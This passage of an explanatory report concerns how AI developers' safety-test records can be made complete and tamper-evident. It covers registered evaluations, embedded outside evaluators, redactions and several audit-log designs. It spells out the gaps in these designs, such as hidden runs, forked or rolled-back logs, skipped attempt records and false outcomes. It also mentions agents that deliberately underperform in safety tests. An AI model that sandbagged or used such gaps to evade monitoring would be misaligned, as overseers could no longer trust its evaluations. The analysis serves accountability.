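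Psychologists have tried a stronger version, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these "Registered Reports" with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that researchers or journals normally leave out many negative results.

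An AI developer could register its evaluations in the witnessed log:

1. Before the test, it enters the hash of the model's weights, the name of the test, the pass mark, the number of runs it plans and a deadline.
2. By the deadline, it enters a result for every planned run. If a run crashed or staff cancelled it, the developer enters the partial output and the reason.
3. Before it releases the model, it signs a statement of how many times it ran the test on any version of the model, registered or not.

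If the developer registers three runs and enters one score, a monitor can see after the deadline that two results are missing. If it registers ten runs, enters all ten scores, and only one passes, readers can see the nine failures and give the pass little weight. Entering the partial output of runs that are stopped early matters because, without it, staff who see a bad score building up could stop the run and call it a technical fault.

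The signed statement is meant to cover runs that the developer never registered. It can't reveal them, but if a file from one leaks, the file proves that the developer signed a false statement. Without the signed statement, the file might only show that the developer hadn't mentioned something it had no duty to disclose.

Clinical trials are harder to hide than AI safety tests. A trial takes months or years and involves hospitals, patients and an ethics committee, so many people outside the company know that it took place. The biology test costs $20 and takes an afternoon, so the developer can run it privately in February, see that the model will pass, and register it in March as a plan. Even in medicine, more than a third of the results in the 2020 study were missing. A registry for AI developers would need both a penalty for unfilled entries and some outside evidence that a test took place.

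### Receipts and computing records

An outside evaluator can supply that evidence if the developer can't run the official test without the evaluator's help. Suppose the evaluator keeps the questions, signs a numbered receipt each time the developer requests a set, and records the receipts in its own log. If that log has four receipts for Model M and the developer's log has one score, readers know to ask about the other three requests.

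Once the developer has the questions, receipts can no longer account for every run, because the developer can put the same 200 questions to the model again with different instructions without creating a second receipt. The evaluator can prevent this by running the test itself, through a connection to the model, and keeping the transcripts. The developer could still practise on similar questions of its own, so the receipts cover only the official test. The contract also has to let the evaluator publish the number of receipts, which it can't do if it has promised to keep the whole engagement secret.

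Computing records are another possible second list. A cloud company records when a customer's job started, how long it ran and how many chips it used, because it bills for them. These records are good evidence about large jobs, such as the training run that would have turned a safe January version into a more dangerous March one, but poor evidence about small ones. Putting 200 questions to a model looks much like a few minutes of ordinary use, and the records don't show what the questions were about. If a developer owns its data centres, it holds the records itself, so they aren't outside evidence.

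Timestamped log entries can still be useful to an auditor who is allowed into the company. Accountants pick entries from a company's ledger and ask for the receipts, to catch invented transactions. They also pick receipts and look for them in the ledger, to catch missing ones. Opening sealed log entries and checking them against the work can catch invented entries, but not missing ones. To test completeness, the auditor has to start from the work, picking computing jobs at random and asking to see the log entry for each. If 5 of 200 evaluation jobs have no entry, a random sample of 40 will include at least one of those 5 about 68% of the time.

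### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026 two developers began letting outsiders see this kind of internal record. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact certain findings.

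OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, the safety research groups Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, from early December.

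| Evaluator and developer | Main material available | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the evaluator can say about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, plus interviews and a private risk report | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on the redacted material |
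| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Models at several stages of training, training data, test results and monitoring records | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Non-public information, and any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

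The last column is the most useful for judging completeness. When an evaluator reports that a developer refused a request or struck out a passage, readers learn that there is something they haven't seen, as they would from an unopened log entry. But an evaluator can report a refusal only if it knew what to ask for. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the team can request more access as it goes and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If nobody tells the team about a test, it can't report a refusal.

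METR's evaluation at OpenAI comes closest to starting from the work itself rather than from the safety records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can sample the model at relevant stages of the run, as well as its outputs and the monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. If METR found a serious failure there that was missing from OpenAI's safety records, reading those records alone would not have revealed the gap.

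People on site may also hear things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might tell them over lunch that the team ran the biology test twice. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish what it learns from such conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken employees, but it restricts Apollo most when there is no record, because independent confirmation is then hardest to find.

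NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of what the company promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff take part, but can screen them only for matters such as security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

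An evaluator also has no first-hand knowledge of what happened before it arrived. One that arrives on 1 March can watch the official test, but it would have to find a run from 20 February in files that the developer had more than a week to alter. A developer can reassure a later evaluator by timestamping its computing records every night, because staff then can't change February's records in March without detection.

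### Reasons to withhold, and what readers lose

Developers have good reasons to withhold some records. Anthropic says that some safety information would help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. A transcript of a biology test may contain the instructions that the test is meant to keep out of circulation. Test questions lose their value once they are public, because later models may train on them. Incident records can contain users' private conversations or describe a weakness that the victim hasn't yet fixed.

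A record withheld from the public can still be shared with selected parties. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers give details of how they train and use their models only to governments. Information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers who contribute information of their own. They acknowledge that the two categories overlap. For example, a new training method that makes a model safer may also be a trade secret.

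METR has given some evidence of how much withheld material matters to readers who rely on an evaluator's word for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed with its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have reached the same conclusion about overall risk but had too much confidence in the monitoring.

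The review appeared under older terms, which let Anthropic veto it or redact any part. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also examined nonpublic material, reading the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and judging the removals against set criteria.

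Redaction had a larger effect in November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

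That explanation is plausible, since evidence about how a company accelerates its research is likely to help its competitors do the same. Readers can't check the explanation, though. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so a second group of experts might have read it differently, but the redactions prevent them from trying. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

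The withheld material was also relevant to a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR, which had seen the private version of the report and other internal data, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

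*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that report, which differed in tone. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ..." In the private version, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to 2.

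Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators' verdicts can't yet stand in for published evidence because the science of whether humanity could lose control of AI is too young. Companies don't yet make structured claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk. Her objection also applies to checking whether a developer's records are complete. An auditor can look for a missing biology score because the developer's framework requires one. But there is no comparable list of the records a developer should keep on whether its models might deceive it, so an auditor can't tell which are missing.

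Where a list exists, a developer can keep a file secret without hiding that the file exists. The log can show each withheld file's type, the reason for withholding it, and which evaluator or regulator has read it. The developer should withhold only what that reason justifies. Security may justify withholding the transcript of the 27% run, which could contain dangerous answers, but the percentage would be of little use to an attacker, so the developer could publish it without the transcript.

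## What published designs for AI audit records guarantee

Researchers and standards writers published several designs for AI audit records in late 2025 and 2026, so a developer doesn't have to build its own system from timestamps, logs and witnesses. Most of these designs record what a deployed system does, such as answering a request, calling a tool or refusing to make an image. A developer makes internal safety decisions far less often, so the speed of recording matters less. But omissions are harder to catch, because perhaps nobody outside the company knows that staff ran a test, whereas the users of a deployed system know what they asked it.

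### RuntimeGuard-AI V2

Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a research prototype that checks each request to an AI system against a policy and keeps a record of the decision:

1. The system applies the policy to the request and gives the decision the next number in sequence.
2. It adds a record to its log. The record contains hashes of the request and of the policy's exact text, so the prompt itself stays private.
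3. Depending on the mode, it either carries on at once or waits until the computer reports that the record is safely on disk.
4. It signs a receipt and returns it with the decision. The receipt gives the record's number and states whether the record is durable, meaning that the computer has saved it.
5. Later, it puts a batch of records, called an epoch, into a Merkle tree. It signs a statement containing the root, the first and last record numbers and the hash of the previous epoch's statement.

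An auditor with a receipt can ask for the matching record, then use an inclusion proof to check that the record is in a signed epoch. The auditor has to get the system's public key from outside the log, since a forger could supply a fake log with a matching key.

The third step involves a trade-off that cryptography can't remove. If the system answers before it saves the record, a power cut can erase the evidence of an answer it has already given. If it waits, every answer takes longer. Beshane measured the cost on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four worker threads:

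| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check with no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed receipt, record not yet saved | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signed receipt after saving the record's data | 16 milliseconds | 240 |
| Signed receipt after full synchronisation | 16 milliseconds | 244 |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower. Extra workers didn't help, because the system saves records one at a time to keep them in order. Throughput stayed near 243 requests a second with one, four or eight workers, while the median wait grew from 4 to 32 milliseconds.

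That might be too slow for a busy chatbot but not for a developer's safety log, where saving a separate record for each of the 200 questions in the biology test would add less than a second. A developer therefore has no good performance reason to use the faster mode for safety decisions, and readers should check that its receipts are marked "durable".

Binding each decision to the policy's text would also help with a release decision. If threshold memo T were the policy, the record would contain T's hash, and staff couldn't later claim to have applied a different threshold. But the system takes the score from whoever submits the request. If staff entered 14% instead of 27%, the system would correctly apply T to a false score. The prototype also handles only one simple text-matching policy, so someone would have to extend it to compare a score with a threshold.

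Beshane is explicit about what the system doesn't protect against:

- **Forks.** Whoever holds the signing key can keep two chains of epochs, so readers need to compare chains or rely on an outside witness.
- **Rollback.** The operator can replace the whole log with an older copy, and the system will accept it as valid.
- **Records not yet in an epoch.** The operator can drop these before signing the next epoch, although someone with a receipt could still object.
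- **False times.** The system doesn't authenticate the timestamps it receives, or the identities of the model and the user. A record made on 9 March could say 3 March.
- **Bypass.** A request that doesn't go through the policy check leaves no record.

Beshane's first RuntimeGuard-AI paper described a more ambitious system based on zero-knowledge proofs, but the released prototype did not reproduce the paper's performance claims. Version 2 drops the proofs.

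The receipts provide a check on internal decisions only if someone outside the company holds them. In a deployed system, the customer who made a request can keep the receipt and demand to see the record. When staff run a test, the developer is both customer and operator, so it can throw away a receipt and its record together. An outside evaluator who submitted the test questions and kept the receipts could demand to see the records, as a customer can.

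### Hash chains with and without an anchor

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library for tracing an AI-assisted conclusion back to its evidence. The library records each step as an event that links to the events it relied on. For example, a manager's sign-off could link to a release decision, which could link to report R, which could link to the test transcripts. An auditor who questioned the release could then follow the links back to the transcripts.

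AuditWeave puts each event's hash into the next event, so a change in the middle breaks the chain. Nakrani tested it by editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events in 2,000 random trials, and it detected every change. But Nakrani assumed that the attacker doesn't recompute the chain afterwards. Recording 100,000 events took about 39 microseconds each, so an operator could change R's score and rebuild a chain of that length, with every hash correct, in about four seconds. Nakrani acknowledges this weakness and leaves the remedy, anchoring the latest hash outside the operator's control, to future work.

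*Agent Flight Recorder* records an AI agent's actions, any human approval, and the software versions involved, and groups these records into epochs. To anchor the log, it hashes each epoch's Merkle root together with the previous epoch's result and publishes the new hash on a public blockchain. In its tests, a hash chain alone missed an edit or deletion of the log's last event, because no later event contained that event's hash. Adding Merkle trees closed this gap, which would matter in a safety log because the latest entry may be the decision to release.

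The anchoring method also gives some protection against forks. A program on the blockchain files each value under the recorder's identity and an epoch number. If the operator anchors two values for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. Ordinary Bitcoin anchoring has no such rule. Readers need to know which program and identity belong to the developer. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests that the operator publish both in a signed document, but a developer that gave the auditor and the board different documents could still keep two histories.

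*Agent Flight Recorder* estimates that 1,000 anchors would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, based on measured usage and assumed prices. At that rate, anchoring a safety log once a day would cost less than a dollar a year. However, the operator can delay an anchor while it decides which version of the log to use, so someone outside the company has to watch for late anchors.

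### Matching attempts to outcomes

RuntimeGuard-AI and *Agent Flight Recorder* protect records that already exist. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) also tries to detect some missing records. SCITT is an IETF architecture in which a log registers signed statements and returns receipts. The proposal is an individual's draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and Kamimura knows of no outside implementations.

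Kamimura's example is an episode in January 2026 in which the chatbot Grok generated millions of harmful images while its provider said that its safeguards were working. Outsiders couldn't check how often it had refused. Under the draft, an AI system writes an ATTEMPT record when it receives a request, before any safety check begins. Afterwards it writes exactly one outcome: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if something failed. An auditor checks that each outcome names a different attempt and that the totals agree:

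attempts = refusals + generated outputs + errors

Suppose a system logs 1,000 attempts in a day, which result in 60 refusals, 930 outputs and 10 errors. If the operator leaves five embarrassing outputs out of the log, the auditor finds 1,000 attempts but only 995 outcomes, and can identify the five requests with no recorded outcome. This works only if the system logs each attempt before it runs the safety check. Otherwise the operator would already know the results and could record only the requests that the check had handled well.

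The operator can get around this in several ways:

- It can skip the ATTEMPT record. With no attempt and no outcome, the two sides of the equation still match.
- It can delete an attempt and its outcome together before registering either. The totals fall to 995 on both sides. The draft's basic setup registers records only once a day, which leaves hours for this. Its strictest setup registers them within seconds.
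- It can record a false outcome, such as DENY for a request that the system fulfilled.

Once an attempt is in the log, the operator can't remove it without breaking the log's history. Fast registration therefore closes most of the second gap, but it doesn't help with the first or the third.

In the January draft, Kamimura wrote that creating the ATTEMPT record first "prevents selective logging". The October revision claims only that selective logging becomes detectable among registered attempts, and adds that requests without an ATTEMPT record stay hidden.

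A developer could use the same method for safety tests by registering an attempt before asking the model the first question, then registering the score. If it did this for both runs of the biology test and hid the first score, readers would see an attempt with no outcome. But staff could also do the first run without registering it. A chatbot's user could notice that the log has no attempt for their request. For an internal test, someone outside the company, such as an evaluator who supplies the questions, would have to be able to notice the missing attempt.

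### NovaFabric and the parties it trusts

NovaFabric combines more of the tools in one system than the other designs do (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026). It records an AI agent's run in a folder of files called a capsule, signs the capsule, gets an RFC 3161 timestamp for it and enters it in a Merkle log. Witnesses can cosign the log's checkpoints. In tests, the software detected all three kinds of tampering tried: changing a field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp. The tests did not cover a forked log, and the witnessing feature is still experimental.

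Seyedkazemi Ardebili first lists the parties that readers have to trust, including the recording software, the program that collects its output, the holder of the signing key, the TSA, and the log's operator and witnesses. Someone with the signing key can sign a capsule containing false statements, and no later check will catch them. When a company buys an agent from a supplier, several of these parties might be independent. In a developer's internal safety log, the developer would normally control the recording software, the collector and the key, so readers would have to trust the party whose conduct they want to check.

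NovaFabric is also designed never to stall the agent it records or make it fail, so it drops or summarises events if its local storage is full. This suits deployed agents better than safety decisions. RuntimeGuard-AI's durable modes return no receipt until the record is saved. A developer about to release a model should likewise wait until the record is saved.

To move an agent from testing into production, staff sign the proposal with one key and sign an approval containing the proposal's hash with a different key. A developer could require the same for releasing a model, with a timestamp on both signatures. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that the signatures prove only that two keys were used, since one person could hold both.

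The evaluation also shows how easily records go missing by accident. An early build seemed to work normally but recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found this by listing in advance the kinds of evidence that each of ten test scenarios should produce, then comparing the lists with the capsules. After repairs, the capsules contained on average 65% of the listed kinds, partly because NovaFabric can't yet record some of them. Checking the capsules' signatures would not have revealed the missing evidence.

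NovaFabric signs its capsules with the 256-bit curve P-256, and RuntimeGuard-AI signs with Ed25519, whose curve is about the same size. Valsorda suspects curves of this size are weak, so a developer adopting either system should also anchor its records. NovaFabric's format allows a switch to a post-quantum scheme. Seyedkazemi Ardebili warns that readers who accept either an old or a post-quantum signature during the switch are only as safe as the weaker scheme.

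### A common format for agent transcripts

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a standard format for signed transcripts of an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. One of their reasons is that comparable transcripts from evaluation and deployment could help reveal an agent that deliberately does badly in safety tests but performs at full strength once deployed.

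In their February draft, revised on 31 August, Birkholz and colleagues state that a signature shows who produced a transcript but not whether it is true. The signer vouches for the times in it. Readers can't detect changes made before signing, and the draft calls for signing only at the end of a conversation or at set checkpoints, which always leaves some time for editing. An agent that controls its own recording can leave entries out. The format has a field that names the recording software separately from the agent, so readers can at least see whose recording they are relying on.

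For the biology test, the format would help an auditor read the transcript and compare it with others. The developer would still need a TSA or a log to establish the date, and someone independent to record the test.

### The designs compared

| Design | Did the record exist by a given time? | Was it created no earlier? | Is it the only version? | Is there only one history? | Is anything missing? |
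|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beshane's RuntimeGuard-AI V2 | No independent evidence of time | Not addressed | One record per request identifier | Forks need an outside observer; rollback is out of scope | Detects gaps in record numbers, but not bypassed requests |
| Nakrani's AuditWeave | Outside anchoring is future work | Not addressed | Not addressed | No defence if the operator recomputes the chain | Assumes honest recording |
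| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Yes, from the blockchain's time | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes, if readers know the right program and identity | Completeness is an explicit non-goal |
| Kamimura's refusal-events draft | The AI system supplies the time; readers can compare it with the time of registration | Not addressed | One outcome per registered attempt | Suggests comparing checkpoints, using several logs or anchoring | Exposes attempts without outcomes, but not missing attempts |
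| Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric | Yes, from an RFC 3161 timestamp | Not addressed | Not addressed | Witnesses cosign checkpoints, but this is experimental | Doesn't cover runs that never reach the log |
| Birkholz and colleagues' conversation records | Needs an outside timestamp or log | Not addressed | Not addressed | Needs an outside log and witnesses | An agent that records itself can omit entries |

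None of the designs establishes the earliest date a record's contents could have. In each, a recorder writes records automatically while the system runs, so if the operator is honest, a record appears moments after the event, much as in Haber and Stornetta's telephone switch. But the operator controls the recorder and could feed it answers saved weeks earlier.

Two of the designs limit rival versions. RuntimeGuard-AI rejects a second, different request with the same identifier, and the refusal-events draft allows one outcome per attempt. Both rules resemble the one-slot rule but lack its most important part, that the developer can't create slots. If staff give two runs of a test different identifiers, each run gets its own valid record.

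Readers should also check what a design means by its security terms. Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, describes a property called "non-equivocation", which sounds like protection against forks. The formal definition is narrower. An attacker wins by finding two different sequences of records, S and S′, whose hash chains end in the same value:

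S ≠ S′ and Link(S) = Link(S′)

Kao's proof shows that two different sequences of the same length can end in the same value only if there is a hash collision. A single anchored value therefore can't stand for both histories. But the two branches of a forked log end in different values, and the developer can anchor both.

Claims about completeness also depend on assumptions. Kamimura calls the matching of attempts and outcomes a "completeness invariant", but it rules out missing records only if the system writes an ATTEMPT for every request. NovaFabric's completeness score depends on a correct list of expected evidence. RuntimeGuard-AI's unbroken record numbers rule out missing decisions only if every request passed through the policy check and nobody with the key has rebuilt or rolled back the log.

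*Agent Flight Recorder* suggests weakening such assumptions with a trusted execution environment, which is protected hardware that can prove what code it is running. The software through which an agent calls its tools would run there, so outsiders could check that the recording code was the published version. The paper's prototype doesn't yet include this. Kamimura cautions that such hardware doesn't by itself establish that a system logged every request. The hardware would show that one machine was recording properly, but the developer could run the biology test on another.
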